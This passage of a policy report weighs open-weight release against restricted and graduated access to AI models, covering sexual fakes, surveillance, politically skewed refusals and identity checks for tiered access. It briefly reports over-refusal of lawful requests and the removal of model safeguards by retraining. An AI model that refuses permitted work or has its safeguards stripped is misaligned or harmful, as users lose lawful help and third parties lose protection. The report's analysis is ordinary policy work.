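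Writers have a similar complaint. A novelist may need a murderer's confession, a satirist a picture of a minister looking ridiculous, and a reporter a summary of extremist posts. Each can run into limits that a company set with other users in mind. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that more people get to decide what output is acceptable. That freedom also allows someone to make sexual pictures of a neighbour.

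Some of these gains do not require open weights. A hosted model with looser rules would serve the novelist as well, but privacy and independence are hard to get without one's own copy of a model. Other gains are smaller than they seem. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so few individuals can run them, and some research requires training data that developers often don't release. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. People who demand proof of added harm seldom demand the same proof of benefits.

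### The open letter of July 2026

These arguments became an industry campaign in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, performed nearly as well as the best American models, and some officials in Washington were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 prompted an open letter published on 24 July.

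Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Its signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

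Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, SpaceX, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Many signatories stand to gain. Axios points out that Nvidia profits from any model that creates demand for its chips, while companies that sell access to closed models have more to lose from free alternatives. Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell closed models, so commercial interest does not explain every signature.

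Anthropic, which sells closed models, was the most prominent absentee from the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might need only a capable model and common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

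AI Frontiers would accept tests as well, so the two sides are closer on procedure than the publicity suggests. They differ over what to do when the results are uncertain. Neither position helps much with the harmful content this report covers. An image model could pass every test Amodei lists and still be very good at making fake nude images of real people. The letter discusses only one misuse of AI in any detail, cyberattack, and does not mention intimate images or CSAM. The reply concentrates on state power, cyberattacks and biology.

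### Who pays while the evidence comes in

Requiring evidence of harm before restricting access means that some people will be harmed while the evidence accumulates. Much of the evidence that open models add to intimate-image abuse, for example, consists of incidents in which someone had already made the images. But restricting access before there is evidence deprives lawful users of a tool because of harms that may never happen.

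Uncertainty about an estimate of harm is a reason to find out more and to prefer reversible decisions. It doesn't change the estimate itself: if the best estimate is that a release will lead to 1,000 extra sexual fakes, it remains 1,000 even if the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 5,000. AI Frontiers treats confidence as a component of risk, alongside the probability and size of the harm, so that a poorly supported estimate counts for less. That is a mistake if it means lowering the estimate.

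The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether a decision can be reversed. A developer can turn a hosted feature on or off later, so it is reasonable to try the feature, provided someone actually monitors the results. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't recall them once they are out, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence of safety before release.

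The wait for evidence may also go on indefinitely. In August 2026, two and a half years after Kapoor and colleagues published their method, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as unclear. If the evidence never settles the question, the default becomes permanent, whether it is to keep models open until they are shown to be harmful or closed until they are shown to be safe.

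### Offenders nobody can find

Punishment deters people only if they expect it. If the police identify one offender in 200 and the fine is $20,000, the expected penalty is $100 per offender. To raise that to $1,000, the police would have to identify ten times as many offenders, or the fine would have to be $200,000, which most teenagers could not pay.

Open weights make it harder to identify people who misuse a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer without monitoring cannot trace a harmful output back to its source, and that users can remove any label that marks the output as AI-generated. A hosted provider, by contrast, has account records that it can give to the police. The most serious internal problem with the case for open release is probably that it weakens the punishment its defenders propose as the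 alternative to restriction.

Supporters of broad access have a partial answer to misuse, which is to go after businesses. A company that sells nudify services needs customers, a payment processor and a web host, and each of these leaves a trail. Payment companies have already refused to serve some of these sites. But this approach does almost nothing to stop a man who runs a downloaded model at home and sends the pictures from an anonymous account.

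### Ten image generators

A more basic problem with marginal risk is that it measures the effect of one developer's restraint, while a legislature needs to know the effect of a rule for every developer. Suppose ten developers publish equally good image models and people use them to make 10,000 sexual fakes a year. If any one developer had withheld its model, its users would have gone to the other nine, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. But most of the fakes would not exist if all ten had withheld their models.

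The same thing can happen over time. A 5% increase in total risk may look tolerable for a single release, but 20 successive increases of that size bring the total to about 2.65 times its starting level. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. The size of the measured increase depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options: the world before modern AI, say the technology of 2023, or a world that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

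Some companies have written the more permissive comparison into their rules. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

The usual remedy is to decide first how much total harm is tolerable, and to count increases in absolute numbers. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But once other developers' models have reached a fixed limit, the next developer has to withhold its model, even though doing so may protect nobody. A rule that binds all developers would avoid this problem for future models, but not for copies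 of existing models that people already have.

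## The criticism that restriction concentrates control over information

A rule that binds every developer needs someone to write, interpret and enforce it. People who distrust whoever controls access may agree that sexual fakes and fraud are serious harms, but they object that restricting access to prevent them would give a few companies and officials power over what everyone else can learn and say. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) warned that broad regulation of open models, based on speculative risks, could undermine democratic values.

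Critics often run four claims together. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and different evidence would refute each.

| Claim | Who gains the power | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms decide what people can write or ask | Developers of the leading models | People can easily get lawful help elsewhere after a refusal, or refusals depend on the harm in a request and not on its politics |
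| Firms learn who asks for what | Developers and cloud companies, and anyone who can demand or steal their records | Providers cannot read or keep requests, and outsiders can confirm this |
| Insiders keep capabilities from the public | Developers' staff, and agencies with early access | Insiders use the same models as the public, or are too little ahead for it to matter |
| Governments gain a single point at which to apply pressure | Whoever holds office | Companies regularly refuse improper demands without suffering for it, or courts stop such demands in time |

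### What a model will help people write

A social network decides whether a finished post can circulate, while an AI developer decides whether its model will help to write it at all. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, explain that this matters because a developer's restriction applies to every request on a subject, not to one post at a time. It also reaches private work that platform moderators never touched, such as drafting, translating and organising. And it is hard to observe, because researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal.

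The law can make such restrictions broader than anyone intended. If a company faces a fine for helping with a forbidden request but no penalty for refusing a lawful one, its safest course is to refuse anything doubtful. Lawyers call this collateral censorship. For example, if a government fines companies for defamatory pictures, their models may also stop drawing lawful caricatures of ministers.

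Liu and colleagues tested whether refusals depend on politics by giving ten models matched requests that differed only in whether a political activity was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China, which general caution alone would not explain. These models also objected more to organising people than to criticising the government, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

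These experiments cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since the models also differ from others in their training data and design. They do show that what looks like an ordinary safeguard can restrict political content. But Chinese rules explicitly require companies to restrict such content, so the finding doesn't show that a developer that blocks sexual fakes will go on to block dissent. The Future of Free Speech and Meta's Oversight Board have also studied model refusals, which provide other evidence on whether restriction concentrates control over information. Gil (2026) describes the Oversight Board's study in *Meta’s Oversight Board Finds Top AI Models Are Hesitant*.

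A refusal can have an effect even if users can get around it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on Chinese censorship which found that small obstacles put off many readers, even when determined ones could get past them. Supporters of restriction rely on the same mechanism to stop opportunistic misusers, but it works just as well on a citizen who is mildly curious about a banned subject.

### Who can read the requests

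Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, warns about surveillance in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, which the Journal of Democracy published in November 2026. Gladstein imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand planning the next day's protest with AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plan. A government can then ask the company for it, and Gladstein argues that big AI companies will comply to stay in business in some countries. A dishonest employee or a spy could also steal it.

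Payment is another barrier to using closed models, unlike downloaded models, which need no card. Gladstein writes that closed models generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian governments.

The argument applies most directly to controls that supporters of restriction value highly. Identity checks, payment records and monitoring connect a request to a person, which deters fraudsters but also endangers dissidents. OpenAI already passes some of what it sees to the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) puts the rate at about two a day, but OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Unless it publishes how many conversations its staff examined and how many referrals were justified, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. The company plans to publish a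 Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Gladstein's remedy, having activists run AI on their own devices, is not ready yet. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need. Gladstein's earlier article in the July *Journal of Democracy*, "How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders", described local AI as a future replacement for renting computing power from companies "that could surveil and censor". A local model also does not protect activists' plans if the police seize the laptop that holds them. And many chatbots have free versions, so the payment barrier mainly affects access to the stronger models.

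Most of the danger Gladstein describes comes from companies hosting models, whether or not they restrict them. A company that ran a model with no refusals, filters or caps would still receive the dissident's plan. Restriction adds to the danger when it requires proof of identity or longer record-keeping, or when it stops developers from releasing models that people could run themselves. A company learns almost nothing new about anyone from a filter that blocks sexual edits of photographs and then discards the request.

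### Models behind closed doors

Restricting public access to a model does not restrict its developer. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the best models known only to company staff were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers need some of that time to train refusals and reduce running costs. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. In the meantime, staff can use the new model in their own work, including building the next one.

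In October 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, argued that rules on AI have to cover this period too. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wrote that safeguards must address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that AI companies had not released the models behind the previous summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Limiting customers' access could not have prevented those attacks, because no customers had access to the models.

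Government agencies can also be insiders. In a June statement, Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that official secrecy keeps information about government AI, including its use in surveillance, from people who might challenge it in court. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* offers tools, training and expertise to the bodies that supervise such uses. That could help an understaffed committee, but it would be learning from a company that sells AI to the agencies the committee supervises.

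The proposed remedies shift power in different directions. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to give the government access to undisclosed models, or at least to report on them. This would reduce the companies' advantage over the state but increase the state's advantage over everyone else. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. That would close the gap between the companies and the public, but it would also give companies a strong reason to release models sooner, which is the opposite of what supporters of restriction want.

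The claim about insiders is weak for sexual fakes, because a developer's staff would gain no power over the public by being the only people who could make them. It is stronger for political persuasion, because a company or agency would have a real advantage in an election if it could produce convincing messages in volume and its opponents could not.

### One place to apply pressure

A government that dislikes what people write with AI can pressure a handful of companies more easily than it can pursue every user. Other internet businesses already face this problem. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Condemns WP Engine for Blocking the Tyranny Tracker in Russia* (2026) accuses a web-hosting company of blocking a site for Russian visitors at the Kremlin's behest, without a court order.

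In the United States, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Department of Defense responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that a federal judge concluded the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. A separate government order later led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to limit the launch.

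The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had happened to Anthropic. It fears that officials could secretly demand control over a model's content as a condition of its release, or give one political party early access before an election and refuse it to the other. It does not report that either has happened.

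Secrecy makes such fears hard to settle. The administration says it has finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it has not published the text. Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, as the group describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government answered on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. They include a seven-page document that appears to be the framework. The public still does not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

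People on the right share the concern. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects a well-meant regulatory choke point to become "a tool of political power" for the next administration.

The dispute with the Department of Defense also supports the case for restricting access. Anthropic could refuse certain military uses because it controlled access to its models. A developer that has published its weights cannot enforce such a refusal, as the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models suggests. Controlling access can therefore help a company resist a government as well as serve it, although what happened to Anthropic may discourage others from trying.

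### A loss that no single user notices

In the test for whether a restriction is worthwhile, these harms belong in K, the harm to society that falls on nobody in particular. Critics worry that people who apply such a test will in practice set K at zero because they count only what users lose.

Suppose a model will not help anyone write leaflets for an unpopular trade union. Each would-be author loses perhaps an hour, which the test counts as a loss to lawful users. Other people miss the chance to read the leaflets, and they do not complain because they never learn what is missing. If the same few models help to write much of what people publish, a small bias in what they refuse could remove one side of an argument from public debate, even if each user loses little.

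The cost is also hard to measure because it appears only when someone abuses the power. Suppose a billion people use restricted models, and each year there is a 1% chance of a serious abuse of the controls that does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost is $100 million a year, or ten cents per user. In the earlier example with one malicious user in 100,000, each malicious user would then have to do $20,000 more harm a year to justify the restriction. Yet there is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without such an abuse, and someone looking back over those years would conclude that K was zero.

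These figures are invented, which weakens the argument, because a critic can always choose a probability and an amount of damage high enough to make any restriction look unjustified. Until there is better evidence on how often people abuse such controls, the possibility of abuse is a good reason to prefer controls that outsiders can inspect and a company can easily undo, but not to reject every control.

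Misuse can damage public debate in the same diffuse way. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) describes repressive governments using generative AI to target people across borders, and calls on the leading AI companies to help curb it. Gladstein's dissident is a likely target. If she stops speaking in public because someone has circulated a sexual fake of her, her audience loses as much as if a model had refused to help with her speech. This is a good argument for blocking fakes of real people, but a weak one for limiting help with political writing, which she needs as much as her opponents do.

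### Rival providers and older gatekeepers

Defenders of restriction reply that no company controls AI as a whole. If one model refuses a novelist's request, the novelist can try another, perhaps from a developer in a different country. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weights model from June 2026, within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Kimi K3 followed in July. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as reacting with a warning that the open approach makes AI "ungovernable", which is an advantage for someone who fears concentrated control.

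Competition weakens the claim about what people can write more than it weakens the other three. Having five hosted models to choose from does not protect a dissident if all five companies keep readable records. Rival companies may each have a stronger model that only their own staff can use. Companies in the same country are also subject to the same government, which in June 2026 affected the releases of both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks.

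There can also be less competition than the number of products suggests. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that several models may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A customer that has built its data, security procedures and staff training around one provider may also find it expensive to leave. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. Supporters of such rules therefore cannot also rely on open models to keep closed ones in check.

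A further difficulty with this reply is that harassers can switch to a rival to avoid a sensible rule, just as novelists can to avoid an overcautious one. When there are many good substitutes, one company's restriction concentrates little power but also prevents little harm. The solution is for all providers to share a narrow rule and set their other rules independently. If every company blocked sexual edits of strangers' photographs but made its own decisions about satire, politics and fiction, harassers would have fewer places to go and writers would still have a choice.

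Another reply is that search engines and social networks already hold this kind of power. Search engines influence which pages people find and keep records of what each person has searched for, social networks control which posts spread, and governments put pressure on both. The comparison is fair for record-keeping and government pressure, where AI companies add to an existing problem. It is weaker for control over what people write, because refusals are harder to count than deleted posts and affect work that people never meant to publish. An existing concentration of power also doesn't justify adding another, though it does provide experience with remedies such as transparency reports and appeals.

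### Censorship that comes with the download

A model with open weights can still contain its developer's political rules. Liu and colleagues found that even open-weights models refused requests about China more often than the same requests about other places. A refusal trained into the weights is present in every copy, unlike a filter around a hosted model, so a Brazilian firm that builds a writing assistant on a Chinese model could pass on political omissions without knowing it.

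People other than the developer can retrain an open model to remove limits on what it will say. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, offers a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards. But people who can remove a political refusal can also remove one that protects third parties. Most users will never retrain a model, and nobody can correct an omission until someone notices it.

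Open weights do make that easier to notice, because a researcher can run matched requests on a fixed copy, publish the results and let others check them. A hosted model is harder to check because the company can change it between tests.

### Secret, vague or beyond appeal

Some critics object more to how companies and governments restrict access than to the restriction itself. Marciniak thinks private control threatens rights most when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. A company can address the last two conditions without lifting any restrictions by publishing its rules, counting its refusals and letting users appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

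The wording of a rule matters as much. If a rule bans sexual edits of a real person's photograph without evidence of consent, users can predict what the model will refuse, outsiders can test it, and someone whom it wrongly blocks can point to the mistake. A ban on "harmful political content", however, lets whoever applies it decide what it covers. If that ban is also secret, nobody can find out whether the model refuses critics of the government more often than its supporters. As far as what people can write is concerned, the criticism is therefore strong against secret, vague or unappealable restrictions and weak against a narrow, public one.

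Several of the critics accept this. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Toh's argument implies more safeguards, since they would also apply to developers.

Better procedure does much less to limit surveillance. A rule can be clear, public and open to appeal and still require a company to identify every user and store every request for years. If the police demand a dissident's plan from the company, the demand may be lawful in their country. Gladstein's objection therefore counts against identity checks, monitoring and a ban on releasing weights, however well they are run. It has little force against removing sexual images from training data or using a filter that keeps no record.

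Once a company has software that blocks one subject, a government can press it to block others, which takes little extra work. A new government inherits whatever influence over the company the last one had. Disclosure and independent courts make it harder for a government to use that influence quietly. Where the courts are not independent, appeals do little to protect users, who are safer if the company has no records to hand over.

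## The case for graduated access, with more capability for verified users

Under graduated access, a developer gives users different capabilities depending on how much harm each capability can do and what the developer knows about the user. Supporters think no single choice between open and closed models suits every case. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, needs help that a developer would be foolish to give everyone, while someone who makes pictures of dragons for fun doesn't need to be verified.

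The right control also depends on whether the developer can undo its decision. A developer can't recall published weights, so supporters ask for more evidence before it releases them than before it gives a verified user an extra capability on a hosted model, which it can later withdraw.

Letting verified users exceed a cap can make the cap easier to justify. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, 10,000 of them malicious, a cap of 30 items a day cost ten million heavy users $10 each, so it was justified only if each malicious user did more than about $11,000 of harm a year. Suppose anyone can lift the cap by proving who they are, at a cost of $2 in time and lost privacy, and that a tenth of the malicious users also pass the check. The cap then prevents 81% of the harm instead of 90%, but the threshold falls to about $2,500 because heavy users lose $2 each instead of $10.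 This result depends on a check that takes little time and privacy from honest users and is hard for malicious users to pass.

### Sorting models into tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose testing a model against specific threats to decide how open it should be. National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One possible format for this assessment is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system meets a defined standard.

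Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with credentials could download it, after applying much as they now do for health and genetic data from UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the model's weights. The sandbox is safer because even a researcher with credentials can leak a download, and a leak can't be undone. But it is less useful to someone who studies a model's inner workings. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

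Toh and Jain start with the people who need AI. They propose three tiers of access, which regulators or a standards body would run instead of the developers.

| | AI for Learning | AI for Exploration | Full-Scale Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Students, teachers and the public | Researchers, developers and businesses | Vetted organisations in fields such as defence and finance |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
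| Conditions | None; anonymous use is acceptable | Registration, identity checks and monitoring, stricter as capability rises | A legitimate need and an accountable organisation |
| Weights | Open | Open or restricted, depending on capability | Not public |
| Records of use | Not required | Linked to identified users | Full logs |

A model's tier depends on its capability, how independently it can act, the field it is for, and its declared purpose together with the evidence that it is safe. If these four measures indicate different tiers, the model goes into the highest. To judge capability, a regulator would look at the computing power used in training, benchmark scores and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities. Independence is rated from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents.

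Suppose someone sells a moderately capable language model as an agent that runs hundreds of social media accounts for weeks without supervision. It would go into the top tier, even though its capability alone might put it in the middle one, because it acts independently for long periods and Toh and Jain count mass communication among the high-consequence fields. The seller could not avoid this by calling it an educational tool, because a declared purpose can only raise a model's tier.

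The scheme is much less useful against sexual fakes. An image generator small enough for a home computer has little general capability, does not act on its own and falls outside the listed fields, so it would probably go into the lowest tier. Toh and Jain accept open weights there because even the worst misuse of a modified version would do limited harm. But an old, small generator can humiliate a real person as thoroughly as a new one. Özcan and colleagues leave a similar gap because they mainly discuss weapons and cyberattacks. A regulator using either scheme to cover harmful content would also have to consider what a single output could do to the person it depicts, even if the model is otherwise weak.

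### One model under two names

Anthropic already runs a graduated scheme on its own servers. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

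The arrangement dates from June, when the company launched the first public version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how questions on guarded subjects went to the company's next-best model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable. On average this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes in response to harmless questions. A lawful user usually loses less from a weaker answer than from a refusal, so this is another way to graduate access, and it requires no identity check.

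Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, and people who need more help with security work can apply for one of them. All three include Mythos.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
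| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic built these arrangements for cybersecurity and biology, and approval in one field gives a user no extra freedom in the other. The program forbids election interference and extortion at every level. It shows that a developer can run tiers in a profession with exams, public registers and employers who can vouch for their staff. It is weak evidence that tiers would work for pictures and voices, where anyone with a camera may be a lawful user.

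### Consent to a picture or a voice

Making images of real people requires their consent, which checking the user's identity does not establish. A man who has shown his passport can still upload a photograph of a stranger without her agreement.

A developer could ask the person in a photograph to take a live selfie, or the owner of a voice to read out a random sentence. The developer would compare the result with the uploaded picture or recording and allow only the uses that person had approved, for as long as they approved them. An actor could license their voice for one audiobook but not for advertisements. An adult who wants to edit a sexual picture of themselves might spend a minute on the check.

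Verifying consent this way has drawbacks for people who aren't customers. The company has to compare faces or voices, so it handles biometric data about anyone who appears in an upload. A violent partner can also force someone to take the selfie. Consent is the wrong requirement for satire, because few ministers would approve caricatures of themselves. It makes more sense to require consent for sexual images and realistic cloned voices, but not for recognisable cartoons. Children cannot consent to sexual images, so no level of access should permit sexual images of children.

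### Adult fiction and the age of the user

Sexual fiction about invented adults harms no third party. An age check would protect young users and let a developer relax a rule that now applies to everyone. OpenAI considered doing this in ChatGPT with what became known as "adult mode". According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the company postponed it repeatedly and had no launch date by September, so the existing limits still applied to adults.

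OpenAI introduced a more restricted version for teenagers. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that it applies to every user the company can detect as under 18 and that it avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Estimating age means that most adults don't have to show a document, but the system will mistake some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults. Mistaking teenagers for adults would become more serious if users classified as adults could access sexual content.

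A teenager whose age OpenAI has correctly identified could still end up with an unsafe chatbot. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

### Volume limits, researchers and newsrooms

Volume is the easiest limit to graduate. A new, anonymous account might get 30 items a day and a verified business several thousand, with the limit rising as the account builds a record of lawful use. In the billion-user example, only the ten million heavy users would have to identify themselves, so the service would hold 1% of the identity records it would hold if it checked everyone. A patient spammer could build good records on many accounts, so the developer would still have to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

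Researchers and reporters sometimes need capabilities that a developer rightly blocks for other users. Someone building a detector may need thousands of fake recordings, and a newsroom may want to test whether a voice generator will imitate a candidate just before an election. A sandbox would suit both, because they could generate and study the material there without releasing it.

Journalists are harder to verify than penetration testers, who can show a certificate. In many countries reporters deliberately have no licence, because whoever issued it would have power over the press. A developer that accepted only people who work for large employers would exclude freelancers and many local reporters. It could instead approve each project, based on what the team will generate, who will handle it, when the access ends, and whether the people depicted are volunteers. But the newsroom would still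 have to describe its investigation to a company that may be the subject of it.

### Passports, selfies and borrowed accounts

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, and says it does not train models on them. It may have to disclose identity data in response to a valid legal demand.

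An identity check should deter people who would be ashamed or afraid to attach their name to a request. A pupil who has just shown a passport is less likely to make a nude picture of a classmate. But if a verified account cost $100 on the black market, the price might put off a prankster but not a fraudster who expects to steal $10,000. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it does not stop a willing accomplice from passing the check and handing over the password. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These requirements make an account harder to lend, but few ordinary customers could meet them.

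A leak harms innocent people, who can change a stolen password but not their face. With Persona, Anthropic does not have to store the images on its own systems, but other companies also use Persona. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes going through Persona for OpenAI's equivalent program. One serious breach at Persona could therefore affect customers of several AI companies.

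Some people are excluded before they can explain what they want to do. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, student cards and digital driving licences, and it does not offer the cyber program on its free plan. This shuts out a refugee with temporary papers or a volunteer programmer who cannot pay. If one heavy user in 20 in the billion-user example cannot pass the check and loses the full $10, these users account for about a fifth of the total cost to lawful users, and the harm needed to justify the scheme rises from about $2,500 to $3,000 per malicious user. A cheap alternative for these people, such as a reference from a known organisation, would recover much of that loss.

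Users who never apply for more access may also lose some privacy. In *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic announced that from June it would keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, on every platform. Stored prompts help the company find people who get past the safeguards. The policy covers Fable and mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic has since exempted some organisations.

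### An order to exclude foreigners

In June 2026 a US government order gave Anthropic a reason to know more about its users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It switched off both models for everyone because, as GovCon Wire reports, it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored access worldwide about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

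In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says AI companies should evaluate whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If Anthropic had held a passport record for every user, Americans could have kept their access. But the government could then have excluded everyone else without inconveniencing any American voter, and might have felt less pressure to lift the order. When a company collects identity records to keep out hackers, a government can also use them to exclude foreigners. That would be much harder if the company only confirmed that someone was an adult or a qualified tester, then discarded the document.

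### Who gets in, and who hears the complaint

The security practitioner's blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program to the checks banks make on their customers. Banks establish each customer's normal activity and examine high-risk customers more closely. The comparison is good, but banks do this under laws that also bind their competitors, while each AI company sets its own entry conditions.

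Anthropic's conditions leave some room for small firms. A testing company without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot get beyond Defense Access. Anthropic and the American government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, which may put off a foreign electricity company that does not want that government to know where its defences are weak. Unequal access gives power to those who have it, so it matters that everyone else can at least read the rules.

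Appeals are the weaker part. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, and users whose accounts it bans can appeal to its own safeguards team. The company can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its published procedure does not include outside review.

Anthropic had immediately approved the researcher who posted on the OpenAI forum, but OpenAI's program kept rejecting the researcher's application even though the Persona check had succeeded. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a software bug, but an appeal should catch that kind of mistake. Toh and Jain would have an independent body certify each model's tier, but they do not describe an appeal for users who are turned away.

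### When a temporary tier should end

Anthropic has widened access quickly. It began in April with a small group of organisations that secure important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Since October, individual security researchers have been able to apply for Mythos.

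However, the public has gained access to the model more than to the guarded capability. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the generally available models still "block most cyber work", although the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. Some entry conditions are also getting stricter. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login. ChatGPT's adult mode shows how a restriction can last without anyone deciding to make it permanent, because the stricter rule stays in force until the company has an alternative it is willing to launch.

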